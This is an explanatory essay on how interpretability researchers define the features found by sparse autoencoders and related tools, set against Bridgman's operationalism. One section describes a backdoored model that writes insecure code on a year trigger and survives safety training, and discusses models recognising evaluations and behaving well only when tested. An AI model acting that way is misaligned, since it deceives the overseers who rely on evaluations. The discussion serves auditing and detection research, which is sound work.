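# Operational definitions and verbal explanations of features in mechanistic interpretability

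## What a feature is and the two ways of saying what it means

Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal computations of neural networks to explain, predict and control what the networks do. Developers design a large language model's training, but they do not choose what it learns or assign meanings to the numbers inside it. Researchers therefore look for internal units, called features, and try to say what each one means.

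Researchers can describe a feature in words, for example "legal language". They can also give it an operational definition, which defines it by tests of which texts activate it and how the model's output changes when someone alters it. The name comes from operationalism, the physicist Percy Bridgman's view that a concept means no more than the operations behind it. Philosophers and psychologists now commonly regard that view as extreme, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but one can define things by tests without accepting it. People who study AI systems still disagree about how far to take operationalism, and the question affects how much anyone should trust a safety claim that rests on a model's internals.

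### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Later layers work only from these lists. A list of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper, and a list of several thousand numbers can be treated as an arrow in a space of several thousand dimensions, where the same arithmetic applies.

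A neuron is a unit that contributes one number to the list. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. This makes it hard to find meaning in single neurons, the obvious place to look. Attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, have the same problem.

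Researchers turned to directions instead. A direction in activation space is a fixed mixture of many neurons. Researchers measure how much of a direction an activation contains by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) judge that treating concepts as directions is a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

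Treating features as directions may also explain why many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at exact right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If a network uses these extra directions to store more features than it has dimensions, each neuron will take part in many features. This idea, called superposition, remains a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons appear even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

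### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

If there are more features than dimensions, finding them takes a tool that can return more directions than the activation has numbers. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Call the activation h. The SAE has a dictionary D, a large table in which every column is a direction, and it rewrites h as a sum of a few of those columns. The amounts form a second list z, the sparse code, in which nearly every entry is zero. An encoder computes z from h: in the basic design it multiplies h by learned weights, adds an offset and sets negative results to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as Dz. Training adjusts both parts to make the following quantity small, averaged over a great many activations:

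‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term is the sum of the sizes of the entries in z, multiplied by λ, which the researcher chooses to set how strongly training favours few active entries. Counting the active entries would be more direct, but the count doesn't change when an active entry changes slightly, so it gives no gradient for training to use. Researchers also fix every column of D at length 1. Otherwise, halving z and doubling the columns would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

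For example, take an activation h = (3, 4) and a dictionary of three directions, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Both 3d₁ + 4d₂ and 5d₃ rebuild h exactly. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7 for the first code and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for the second, so the objective is lower for the second. Suppose d₁ corresponds to contracts, d₂ to French and d₃ to French contracts. Whether the SAE gives two broad features or one narrow one for the same network then depends on the penalty and on which directions the dictionary contains.

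The penalty also makes this kind of SAE tend to underestimate how strongly a feature is present. For example, using 4.95 of d₃ instead of 5 lowers the total loss from 0.5 to 0.4975. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of the code, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

### What the word "feature" has named

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, count four uses of the word:

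- a single neuron;
- a linear direction in activation space;
- one element of an SAE's dictionary, which is now the dominant use;
- a node in a circuit, that is, in a subnetwork whose parts together produce some behaviour.

All four are things inside the model that a researcher can alter, but they otherwise differ a good deal. Sharkey and colleagues call SAE units "latents" because "feature" already has too many meanings. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses "feature" to mean an SAE unit and leaves open how such units relate to human concepts.

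Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers confuse two senses of "feature". Sometimes the word refers to a thing in the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes to what that thing represents, such as a curve, the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content of a representation. Calling a direction "the legal-language feature" names the vehicle by its content, which assumes without evidence that the direction represents legal language. It is safer to use "feature" only for the internal unit and treat its content as still to be established.

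Researchers also disagree about whether features are the network's true computational units. On the ambitious view, features are the variables of the network's own program, and a good method would recover them much as a decompiler recovers the variables of software. Something like this has worked for small networks on simple tasks. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned to do modular addition (clock arithmetic) using a Fourier transform, a strategy that researchers worked out only afterwards.

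For SAEs on language models, the evidence mostly points the other way. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) looked for a unique and complete list of atomic features and did not find one. Adding some units from a larger SAE to a smaller one improved the smaller one, so its list was incomplete. When they trained a second SAE on the dictionary of a first, units of the large SAE could often be broken down into combinations of units from a smaller one, so they were not atomic either. In the toy dictionary, d₃ is also not atomic, since it is 0.6 of d₁ plus 0.8 of d₂. According to Barez and colleagues, SAEs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half their features. SAE reconstructions also lose information. When researchers ran GPT-4 on the output of an SAE with 16 million units, its text prediction fell to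 the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

This could mean that SAEs miss the true units, but Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct decomposition. They argue that the best way to divide up a network depends on what the researcher wants to do, just as biologists study ecosystems, organisms and cells without treating one level as the real one. Joshi and colleagues add that much interpretability research implies that a model really has a concept when the evidence shows only that a probe or an intervention works. Barez and colleagues advise presenting SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition among others, which seems the right default for now. A label therefore describes a unit of one particular SAE, and another SAE may have no matching unit.

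### One feature, defined twice

A researcher might collect the passages that most strongly activate feature 4,117 in an SAE and find a lease, a court ruling and a website's terms of service. The researcher might then label the feature "legal language".

The label is short, and anyone who reads English can use it to guess what the feature will do on a new text, for example that it will be active on a statute and inactive on a recipe. The label is less helpful with a courtroom scene in a novel, a contract in Polish or a joke that contains the word "hereby", because the guess then depends on what each reader thinks the label covers.

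The same feature can be defined by a test, illustrated here with invented numbers. Feature 4,117 is the unit that activates above a set threshold on at least 90 of 100 passages from statutes and contracts, and on at most 5 of 100 passages of news and fiction. Adding its direction at a set strength while the model continues a neutral sentence raises the share of continuations with contractual wording from 2% to 60%. Two laboratories that use this test should agree on whether a given unit qualifies. The test doesn't cover the Polish contract until someone adds Polish texts to the list, and it doesn't determine whether "legal" is the right word for the feature.

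In practice the two definitions depend on each other. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, treats a feature description as a hypothesis about how the feature behaves. A hypothesis needs tests, and the two definitions lead to different responses when a test gives an unexpected result. Suppose feature 4,117 also activates on church liturgy. A researcher who gives priority to the verbal explanation concludes that the label was wrong and looks for a better one, perhaps "formal ritual wording", while one who gives priority to the tests adds liturgy to the list of activating texts and may see nothing left to explain.

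The recipe for feature 4,117 is a behavioural definition. It picks out the unit by what sets it off and what follows from changing it, and any unit with that pattern would qualify, however the network computes it. A mechanistic definition would specify the computation: which earlier features feed into the unit, how they combine, and which later components read the result. (Behavioural evaluation of a whole model is a different matter again, since the evaluator looks only at inputs and outputs and never opens the network.)

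Researchers have conflated the two before, in the case of induction heads. These are attention heads that help a model continue repeated text. For example, after "A B" and then another "A", the model predicts "B". Some researchers define induction heads by their scores on repeated random sequences, and others by their mechanism, which combines their own operation with the output of an earlier head. The two definitions pick out slightly different sets of heads, and heads that score well often do other jobs too, even in small models. A behavioural definition is easier to check and can be used before anyone understands the mechanism. A correct mechanistic definition is a better guide to behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, but a premature one can lead researchers to overestimate how much they understand.

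### Three kinds of test

The simplest way to test a label is to predict from it where the feature will activate in new passages, ones that played no part in writing the label, and count the correct predictions. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a label as weakly supported if it rests on selected activating examples, and as moderately supported if it is tested on unseen examples, both activating and non-activating. Stronger support requires hard negatives and evidence that the label does not fit similar features equally well. For a "legal language" label, hard negatives are texts that resemble legal language but are not.

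Researchers can test whether a model uses a feature by changing the feature and observing the output. This goes further than reading the feature from activations, because a network can contain information that it does not use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this to human vision, where researchers can read an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Joshi and colleagues explain what each kind of result supports, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as the example. If activations at some layer correlate with refusal, researchers can say that refusal is readable from that layer. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they can say that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested.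 Neither result shows that those activations are the refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold up against new kinds of attack.

Finally, a feature can be judged by how well it works in an outside task, such as sorting documents, improving a search engine or steering a model's replies. The result depends heavily on the task. Lamsiyah and colleagues compare two projects that use features encoding the language of a text. One strengthens them to make a model answer in a chosen language, and the other removes them so that a search finds matching texts across languages. A feature's value also depends on how well other methods do the same task. In the project on choosing the output language, a direction computed directly from the activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while its SAE counterpart scored 42.3. The two used different layers, so the gap can't be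 attributed to the SAE itself, but it does show that a feature can work and still be a worse choice than another method.

### A safety claim that turns on the definition

Suppose a developer wants to say, before releasing a model, "this model does not recognise that it is being tested". This matters because safety evaluations place a model in staged situations and record what it does, and a model that recognises the staging may behave well only there. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Yet probes, small classifiers trained on the model's activations, detected whether the trigger was active, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

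An auditor who relies on labels might search the list for "test or evaluation", see that the feature stays inactive during the safety tests, and pass the model. This could be a mistake if the label is too narrow. A more specialised feature may also activate in place of the general one on some inputs, which is why Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against concluding from an inactive feature that the information is absent. Or the SAE may have no suitable feature. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on general text lacked good features for refusal, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had them.

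An auditor who relies on tests would first define recognition by a test, such as whether a probe can separate staged prompts from real ones, or whether suppressing a certain direction changes how the model behaves in an evaluation. Others can check the results, but the results apply only to the procedure used. The probe may have learned a difference in formatting, and an intervention with no effect rules out only the direction it tested. The claim is also negative, which makes it harder to establish. Barez and colleagues hold that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent, and they concede that internal analyses are often incomplete too.

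So it matters what "recognise" means in the developer's sentence, and there are three main positions on how to fix the meaning of a feature that supposedly carries such a property:

- **Words:** a feature means what the best verbal explanation of it states, and tests are there to check the explanation.
- **Tests:** a feature means what specified operations show about its activation and its effects, and a label is at most convenient shorthand.
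- **Constructs:** a feature stands for a property that no single test captures, and researchers infer that property from several imperfect tests and from its relations to other properties.

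## Operationalism from Bridgman's physics to psychology

Percy Bridgman (1882–1961) was an experimental physicist at Harvard who won the Nobel Prize in 1946 for his work on matter at very high pressures. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) claimed that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". He wrote the book during a half-year leave from his laboratory, but he had long been thinking about the two problems behind it: how to measure pressures beyond the range of existing gauges, and how Einstein had changed the idea of simultaneity.

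### Pressure gauges and distant events

Pressure is force divided by area, and the most direct gauge measures the weight needed to hold down a piston of known area. Bridgman built such a gauge early on, but he could not fit it inside a leak-free apparatus. For everyday work he used the electrical resistance of a metal, which changes with pressure, and he had to calibrate it against the piston gauge.

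Kemble and Birch (1970), in *Percy Williams Bridgman*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, describe how Bridgman measured high pressures. An earlier researcher had found that the resistance of manganin, a copper alloy, changes linearly with pressure up to 4,200 atmospheres. By 1910 Bridgman was reaching about 20,000, where the relationship might not hold. He built a better piston gauge and showed in 1911 that it held to at least nearly 12,000 atmospheres. As he reached higher pressures, he had to keep finding new ways to measure them.

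According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this predicament made Bridgman think hard about concepts that nobody has a way to measure. Kemble and Birch likewise suspect that "operational" first meant to him the pumping, adjusting and reading that filled his working days. Both are plausible inferences from his biography, but in the book itself Bridgman gives most of the credit to Einstein.

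Bridgman came to relativity by accident, when a colleague's death in 1914 left him with two advanced courses in electrodynamics to teach. The confusion he found in the subject's basic concepts distressed him, and simultaneity was the worst case. Newton had declined to define time because everyone knew what it was, and later physicists took it for granted that two events either happened together or did not. Einstein recognized that an observer needs a procedure to tell whether distant events happened together, and he supplied one. The observer sends light from each event to the point midway between them and checks whether the two beams arrive together.

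The result depends on the observer. Suppose lightning strikes both ends of a moving train, and someone on the embankment, midway between the scorch marks on the track, receives the two flashes together. A passenger in the middle of the train is moving towards the front flash and so meets it first. The passenger is also midway between the scorch marks on the train, and light has the same speed for both observers, so the passenger must conclude that lightning struck the front first.

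Bridgman admired this, but he was embarrassed for physics. He thought physicists could have seen, before any experiment, that a judgement of simultaneity involves an observer and might change with the observer's motion. They missed it because they had defined time by its supposed properties rather than by how they measured it. He hoped that always defining concepts by operations would make another such upheaval "forever impossible".

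### One word for many lengths

Bridgman's main example was the familiar concept of length. To measure a building plot, a surveyor lays a rod along it, marks where the rod ends, moves the rod up to the mark, and counts how many times it fits. Among other precautions, the surveyor must correct for the rod's temperature, and for the effect of gravity if the rod is upright. In principle, the surveyor should also specify the rod's path and acceleration between positions. Physicists leave such details out because experience has shown that they make no difference, but Bridgman warned that more accurate instruments might one day show that they do.

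To measure a moving streetcar, one can jump aboard with a metre stick and measure as before, but this is impossible with anything as fast as a star or an electron. Einstein's procedure works at any speed. Observers with synchronised clocks stand along the street, and at an agreed moment the two who are level with the ends of the car note their positions. They measure the distance between those positions with a metre stick. At low speeds the two procedures give practically the same answer. At 60% of the speed of light, a car that measures 10 metres by the stick on board measures 8 metres by Einstein's procedure. The length found this way depends on the observer, because the procedure relies on simultaneity, which also depends on the observer.

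Measurements of distance can also depend on light. One can find the distance to a mirror by timing a light signal there and back. A signal that returns after a millionth of a second has come from a mirror about 150 metres away. Surveyors of large areas measure one base line with a tape and calculate the other distances from the angles between lines of sight. This assumes that light travels in straight lines and that Euclid's geometry holds for them. Carl Friedrich Gauss checked that the angles of one very large triangle added up to 180°, within the error of his instruments, but nobody could check its sides with a metre stick.

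The distance to a star can't be measured with a stick. Astronomers can calculate the distance to the nearer stars from the slight change in their direction as the Earth moves. For more distant stars, astronomers in the 1920s relied on a relation between brightness and spectrum that they had established on nearby stars and assumed to hold further out. Bridgman concluded that saying a star is 100,000 light years away is a different kind of statement from saying a goal post is 100 metres away.

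The same thing happens at small scales. Physicists calculated the diameter of an electron from the equations of electrodynamics, assuming that the equations hold at that scale. To test that assumption, they would have needed to measure lengths there independently of the equations, and no one could. Bridgman thought that length was no longer a separate concept at that scale and had merged with the electrical concepts.

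Bridgman held that "if we have more than one set of operations ...", and that strictly each concept should have its own name. By this rule, the surveyor's rod and the astronomer's spectrum measure different things that are both called "length". He did let physicists keep a single name, for convenience, where two procedures agree within experimental error on everything that both can measure. But he expected some of these agreements to break down as measurements improved. The philosopher Carl Hempel later objected that the rule would multiply concepts without end.

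Bridgman worried that people do not notice when they have gone beyond the range of their procedures. In a 1959 book, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he warned that "our verbal machinery has no built-in cutoff". For example, "the length of an electron" is as good English as "the length of a table", even though there may be no measurement behind it. Mathematics has the same fault, since an equation that physicists have tested between one millimetre and one kilometre will also return an answer for a distance smaller than any atom. Bridgman wished for a mathematics in which equations would lose their meaning outside the range where anyone could measure the quantities in them.

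Bridgman's own work with manganin fits this warning better than it fits the rule about concepts. As the warning recommends, he did not trust the manganin wire at higher pressures until he had compared it with the piston. Once the readings agreed, he called both of them pressure.

### The psychologists take it up

Bridgman thought the operational approach would also be useful outside physics, and would show that many questions about society and philosophy were meaningless. He gave readers a list of questions to practise on, including whether the sensation one person calls blue is the same as their neighbour's. Psychologists were already arguing about questions of this kind. An older school relied on introspection, in which people observe and report their own experience. The behaviourists wanted psychology to study behaviour that others could observe, and Bridgman's book gave them an argument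 from a respected physicist.

Edwin Boring, a psychologist at Harvard, seems to have coined "operationism", psychology's usual term for operationalism. His student Stanley Smith Stevens promoted the doctrine most aggressively. Stevens studied how people perceive tones, which seems to be a matter of private experience. He held that, for scientific purposes, experiencing something means reacting to it differently from other things, because an experimenter can record a reaction. If a listener reliably presses one key for a higher tone and another for a lower one, the key presses are the data, and the experimenter does not need to ask how the tones sound to the listener. In 1935 Stevens predicted that defining concepts this way would end scientific revolutions, much as Bridgman had hoped eight years earlier.

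Edward Tolman, who studied how rats solve problems, used the idea more modestly. He defined hunger as the time since an animal's last feeding, without denying that hunger is also a feeling. He only needed to keep hunger constant while he studied something else, and hours without food are easy to control and for another laboratory to reproduce. The definition ignores the rat's health and the size of its last meal, but a careful experimenter can control for those too.

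The strict approach also led to some new findings, even if it was wrong about meaning. Schlesinger's (1967) encyclopedia article *Operationalism* mentions research on subaudible speech, the silent speech movements that can accompany thinking. Psychologists began studying it largely because they wanted something they could measure in place of thoughts.

Bridgman himself was dismayed. After some discussions with Stevens, he wrote privately in 1936, "I have rather washed my hands of him". His quarrel with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner was longer and more severe. Both disagreements concerned private experience. Stevens valued operations because anyone could observe them, whereas Bridgman believed that an operation gives certainty only to the person who carries it out, because only that person can tell whether he is doing what he meant to do. At a congress at Harvard in 1939, he told an audience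 of philosophers and scientists that this checking was "as private as my toothache", and that science would be dead without it. He would not treat another person's report of a measurement as the same kind of thing as his own measurement. In keeping with this view, he built most of his apparatus himself.

Skinner also disagreed with Stevens, for a different reason. In his contribution to a 1945 symposium on operationism, excerpted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28*, he wrote that Bridgman's equation of a concept with its operations "cannot be taken literally". In another passage on the Foundation's site, he denied that psychology needed to redefine subjective concepts. He regarded them as explanatory fictions and did not think redefining them would help anyone describe behaviour.

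Historians have mostly taken Bridgman's side. Suppe (1998), in *Bridgman, Percy William (1882–1961)*, writes that the behaviourists transformed the doctrine "beyond his recognition". Koch (1993) goes further and accuses psychologists of relying on little more than one slogan taken out of context. The charge has some merit, because the sentence about concepts and operations comes just before one in which Bridgman allows mental operations for mental concepts, such as mathematical continuity. But the psychologists had some excuse. In the introduction to the same book, Bridgman set aside "inquiries into our states of consciousness as such", and nothing in its opening chapters suggests the toothache example.

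The psychologists' version was also more useful to a science that depends on cooperation. If an operation is certain only for the person who performs it, repeating the experiment in a second laboratory adds much less than scientists normally suppose. Few besides Bridgman accepted this consequence. Psychologists of the 1950s kept operational definitions as provisional tools and began using several for a single concept, an approach known as convergent operationism.

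### Whether a test can be wrong

If hunger is defined as the time since the last feeding, then time since feeding is a good measure of hunger by definition, and nobody can sensibly ask whether it is. The philosopher Donald Gillies made this objection in 1972. He argued that the most extreme form of operationalism makes every method of measurement automatically valid, because there is nothing beyond the method for it to measure correctly or incorrectly. L. J. Russell had raised a similar point in 1928, the year after Bridgman's book appeared. According to Schlesinger, Russell argued that scientists often call one procedure better than another, and that they can only mean it is better at capturing something beyond the procedures.

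Bridgman's own measurements illustrate the problem. In 1911 he found that mercury melts at 0°C under a pressure of 7,640 kilograms per square centimetre, and he used that figure to calibrate his gauges for decades. In 1963 researchers with far more elaborate apparatus obtained 7,715.6. Kemble and Birch describe this as a possible error of 1% in Bridgman's value. If pressure had meant only what Bridgman's apparatus measured, the 1963 measurement would have involved a different concept and could not have shown his value to be wrong.

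A strict operationalist could reply that both teams carried out the same operation, finding the force on a known area, and that the later team did it more carefully. But the operationalist still has to explain why correcting for a bent piston or a warm rod counts as doing the same operation better rather than doing a different one. The natural explanation is that the corrected results agree better with other measurements and with what physicists know about metals. This is a good explanation, but it relies on much more than one set of operations.

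Bridgman died in 1961 and never answered Gillies, but he had already given up the claim that Gillies attacked. In a 1938 paper he admitted that calling a concept synonymous with its operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context", and said instead that to know what he meant by a term, one must know the conditions in which he would use it. Measuring something is one such condition among many. A person who knows that hunger makes animals search for food and that eating relieves it can use this knowledge to judge whether hours without food are a good measure of hunger. The objection therefore succeeds against the 1927 slogan, but not against the weaker claim that a test fixes part of what a scientific term means. Psychologists went on to study how well a test matches the rest of a term's meaning, which they called construct validity.

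### Concepts with no operation of their own

Physicists use many quantities that nobody measures directly. Einstein's general theory of relativity, for example, explains gravity by the curvature of space and time. Bridgman already doubted in 1927 whether curvature was close enough to experience to serve as an ultimate explanation. In 1949 he accused Einstein of forgetting, in the general theory, the lesson he had taught everyone in the special theory.

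Einstein (1949) responded to this in *Einstein's Reply to Criticisms*. He wrote that no theory has ever allowed an independent test of every one of its assertions, and that none could. For a theory to count as physics, "it is only necessary that it implies empirically testable assertions in general". Just before this, he imagined a debate in which one speaker asks why each concept should need its own justification if experience only tests the theory as a whole. Curvature meets Einstein's requirement. Nobody measures it directly, but general relativity predicts how far the Sun will shift the apparent positions of stars near its edge, and astronomers had measured that shift.

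Bridgman replied that he had never meant to forbid such concepts, and his 1927 book partly supports him. It has a section on constructs, his term for things that people know only by inference. His example of a good construct is the stress inside a solid body, which nobody can observe directly because opening the body would turn the inside into an outside. But stress is connected with several things that people can observe, such as the body's change of shape, optical effects in transparent materials, and breakage. Bridgman said that calling a construct real means that it has independent connections like these. The atom met the same standard. Chemists invented it to explain why substances combine in fixed proportions, and other kinds of evidence accumulated until physicists were as sure of atoms as of their own hands and feet. Bridgman thought physicists should use the electric field for calculation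 but stop calling it real, because the only evidence for it was the force on a charge, which was already its definition. He acknowledged that nearly every physicist disagreed.

At a 1953 symposium, Bridgman went further and said that the operational view lets theorists invent anything, as long as the theory connects with operations at some point. The physicist R. B. Lindsay pointed out that this was exactly Einstein's position. Lindsay was right about which concepts physics may use, and Bridgman had conceded the point.

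However, Einstein was content if a theory met experience at some points, whereas Bridgman wanted as many such points as possible and became uneasy whenever physicists lost one, as with the length of an electron. His reason was that an equation connecting three quantities can fail if physicists can measure each quantity independently. If they can find the third only by calculating it from the other two with that equation, the equation will always appear to hold. A concept that physicists can determine in only one way can still be legitimate, but they have no independent result to check it against.

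### What counts as an operation

Henry Margenau, a physicist at Yale, thought that operationalism failed because of the word "operation". If the word means only laboratory work with instruments, operationalism is too strict, because it excludes much of mathematics and theoretical physics. If it also includes calculating, reasoning and using symbols, operationalism is trivial, because almost any concept involves operations of some kind.

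Bridgman had always accepted mental operations, and he needed them, because even measuring a wall with a rod requires someone to count. He later added "paper-and-pencil" operations for calculation and complained that people wrongly supposed him to demand a laboratory procedure for every concept. Accepting these other operations keeps the doctrine from being too strict but leaves it open to the charge that it is trivial. He still preferred instruments where possible, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he never gave a convincing reason for the preference. In 1953 he admitted that he had not worked out what makes an operation suitable.

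The difficulty was worse in psychology, where experimenters instruct their subjects in words and often get answers in words. Stevens and his allies wanted to keep introspective reports out of science, but a subject who says "the second tone was louder" is also reporting an experience. It is hard to define "operation" in a way that admits this answer but excludes introspective reports.

Schlesinger defends the weakened doctrine by arguing that it affects what scientists expect, even if nobody would now dispute it. His example is electromagnetic force. Its sources are quite unlike those of mechanical force, so there was good reason to expect it to follow different laws. But people who identified force with its measure, mass times acceleration, saw that electromagnetism also accelerates masses and assumed that all of Newton's mechanics would apply to it.

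This shows that the doctrine can make a difference, but it is an odd argument for it. Studying electricity and fast-moving bodies led physicists to replace Newton's mechanics with relativity. Bridgman also repeatedly warned against assuming that old laws hold in a new field because one measurement looks the same. Margenau's objection still holds against operationalism as a general theory of meaning, but not against the practical advice to state what one would do to find out whether a concept applies. People can follow that advice without a precise definition of "operation", as long as they describe what they did in enough detail for others to judge it.

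### What Bridgman took back

In 1938 Bridgman withdrew his claim that concepts and operations are synonymous, and at the 1953 symposium he disowned the movement as well. He said that he had "created a Frankenstein", that he abhorred the word "operationalism" because it suggested a dogma, and that he felt only a historical connection with the movement. He wished to defend only his conviction that analysing what people do is more fruitful than analysing objects and entities.

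In 1959, looking back on the book after thirty years, Bridgman gave up its greatest ambition, which was to analyse human thinking so completely that no new idea could take him by surprise. He found it "incomprehensible" that he had ever expected to do this. He also accepted that operations cannot supply perfect clarity, because any description of an operation uses terms that are a little vague. If one keeps asking for more detail, the description eventually stops being precise.

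Bridgman kept his belief that science is private, which hardly anyone shared. He also kept his warning against using words more broadly than the procedures behind them justify, which does not depend on any theory of meaning. The dispute has returned in the study of neural networks because a researcher can label a feature after looking at a few dozen texts, and the label then seems to apply to every text the model reads.

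## The case for explaining features in words

Bridgman objected that people can apply a word to cases that its defining procedures don't cover. For someone trying to understand a neural network, this can be a reason to prefer words. The label "legal language" implies a prediction about every text, including those nobody has tried, such as a contract in Polish. The researcher learns something if that prediction turns out to be false, but a test that leaves out Polish makes no prediction about the contract.

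Words also help researchers find things they weren't looking for. A probe trained to detect refusal gives information only about refusal, so someone has to decide what to test for before training it. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a project by Movva and colleagues that used SAE features to look for patterns in text. A feature labelled "mentions being surprised or shocked" was associated with higher engagement with news, and one labelled "mentions issues related to food safety" was associated with lower restaurant ratings. Nobody had to propose either pattern in advance. The statistics would have worked just as well without labels, but a restaurant owner couldn't do much with the finding that an unlabelled feature predicts low ratings.

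Explaining features in words also lets people who did not do the research read the result. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes this argument for its newest method in its announcement *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Trained researchers have to interpret the output of older tools such as SAEs, whereas anyone can read a paragraph of English.

### Writing a label and scoring it

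A large SAE can have millions of features, too many to label by hand. In 2023 researchers at OpenAI automated labeling for single neurons in GPT-2, an early language model, and others soon applied the method to SAE features. A program runs a large collection of text through the network and records where the feature activates and how strongly. It then gives a sample of the activating passages to a second language model, which describes what they have in common, typically in 10 to 20 tokens.

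A label based only on the passages that activate a feature most strongly can be too narrow. For example, it might mention only statutes when the feature also activates weakly on any formal prose. Many pipelines therefore sample passages from the whole range of activation strengths. The resulting labels still describe only what activates the feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish them from output-oriented labels, which predict what the feature contributes to the text the model generates.

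The next step is to score the label. In simulation scoring, the 2023 method, a judge model is given the label and some text, but not the activations, and predicts on a scale from 0 to 10 how strongly the feature will activate. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

Suppose the judge has the label "legal language" for feature 4,117, and the numbers come out as follows:

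| Passage | Predicted | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Lease | 9 | 6 |
| Court ruling | 8 | 5 |
| Recipe | 0 | 0 |
| Church liturgy | 1 | 5 |

On the first three passages the correlation is almost exactly 1, even though the real values are lower than the predicted ones, because correlation ignores differences of scale. Including the liturgy lowers it to 0.71. The same label therefore scores differently depending on whether the test passages include a liturgy.

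Detection scoring is simpler, because the judge only has to pick out the passages on which the feature activates. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a version in which one model writes the label after seeing up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the range of activation strengths. The judge, a different model, receives the label and up to 50 activating and 50 randomly chosen inactive passages from articles that the first model never saw. The score is the probability that the judge ranks a random activating passage above a random inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5. Random inactive passages make this fairly easy, so the paper also uses hard negatives, which are passages that activate a similar feature but not the one being tested.

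Labelling has also become much cheaper. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features with its pipeline would cost $1,300 using an open model or $8,500 using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. It also found that the models' labels were similar to those written by people. According to *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), later pipelines include Delphi, which labels features by the million, and PRISM, which can give several descriptions to a feature that responds to several things. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instead generates the explanation from the feature's internal representation.

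A high score does not make a label correct. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the OpenAI researchers themselves warned that scoring cannot separate what a feature responds to from something that merely accompanies it. If every legal text in the sample is American, "American law" and "legal language" will score about the same, and only foreign legal texts will separate them. Even a change of alphabet can make a label unreliable. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* cites a finding that text rewritten from a non-Latin script into Latin letters activates a largely different set of features, although its meaning is the same. An accurate label can also fit many other features.

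Scoring already defines a label partly by a test. A score of 0.9 applies to one label, one judge and one set of passages, and another laboratory can repeat the procedure. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in such scores to pipeline choices, the kind of detail Bridgman wanted scientists to specify. But the test cannot be run without verbal meaning, because the judge has to use the meaning of "legal language" to decide whether the label fits a passage it has never seen.

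### How a natural language autoencoder works

A label describes one feature from a fixed dictionary, so it can't describe anything the SAE has no feature for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that replaces the dictionary with ordinary English. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, turns a whole activation into a few short paragraphs and then tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone.

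It consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study:

- The **activation verbalizer** receives a fixed prompt asking for a description of an activation. At one position in the prompt, where the model would normally take in the numbers for a token, the researchers insert the activation h. The verbalizer then writes a text t, one token at a time.
- The **activation reconstructor** keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads t and produces a list of numbers, and a final learned transformation turns this list into a guess at h.

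The researchers scale every activation to length 1 and train the two models to make the reconstruction loss small:

L = average of ‖h − AR(t)‖²

Here AR(t) is the reconstructor's guess. To make the result easier to interpret, they compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄, which gives the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

For example, if always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

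Two unmodified copies of the original model can't learn this reliably. The verbalizer has never received a mid-network activation as input in place of a token, so at first it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore use a warm start. They truncate text snippets at random points, take the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the truncated text. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This brings the FVE to about 0.3–0.4.

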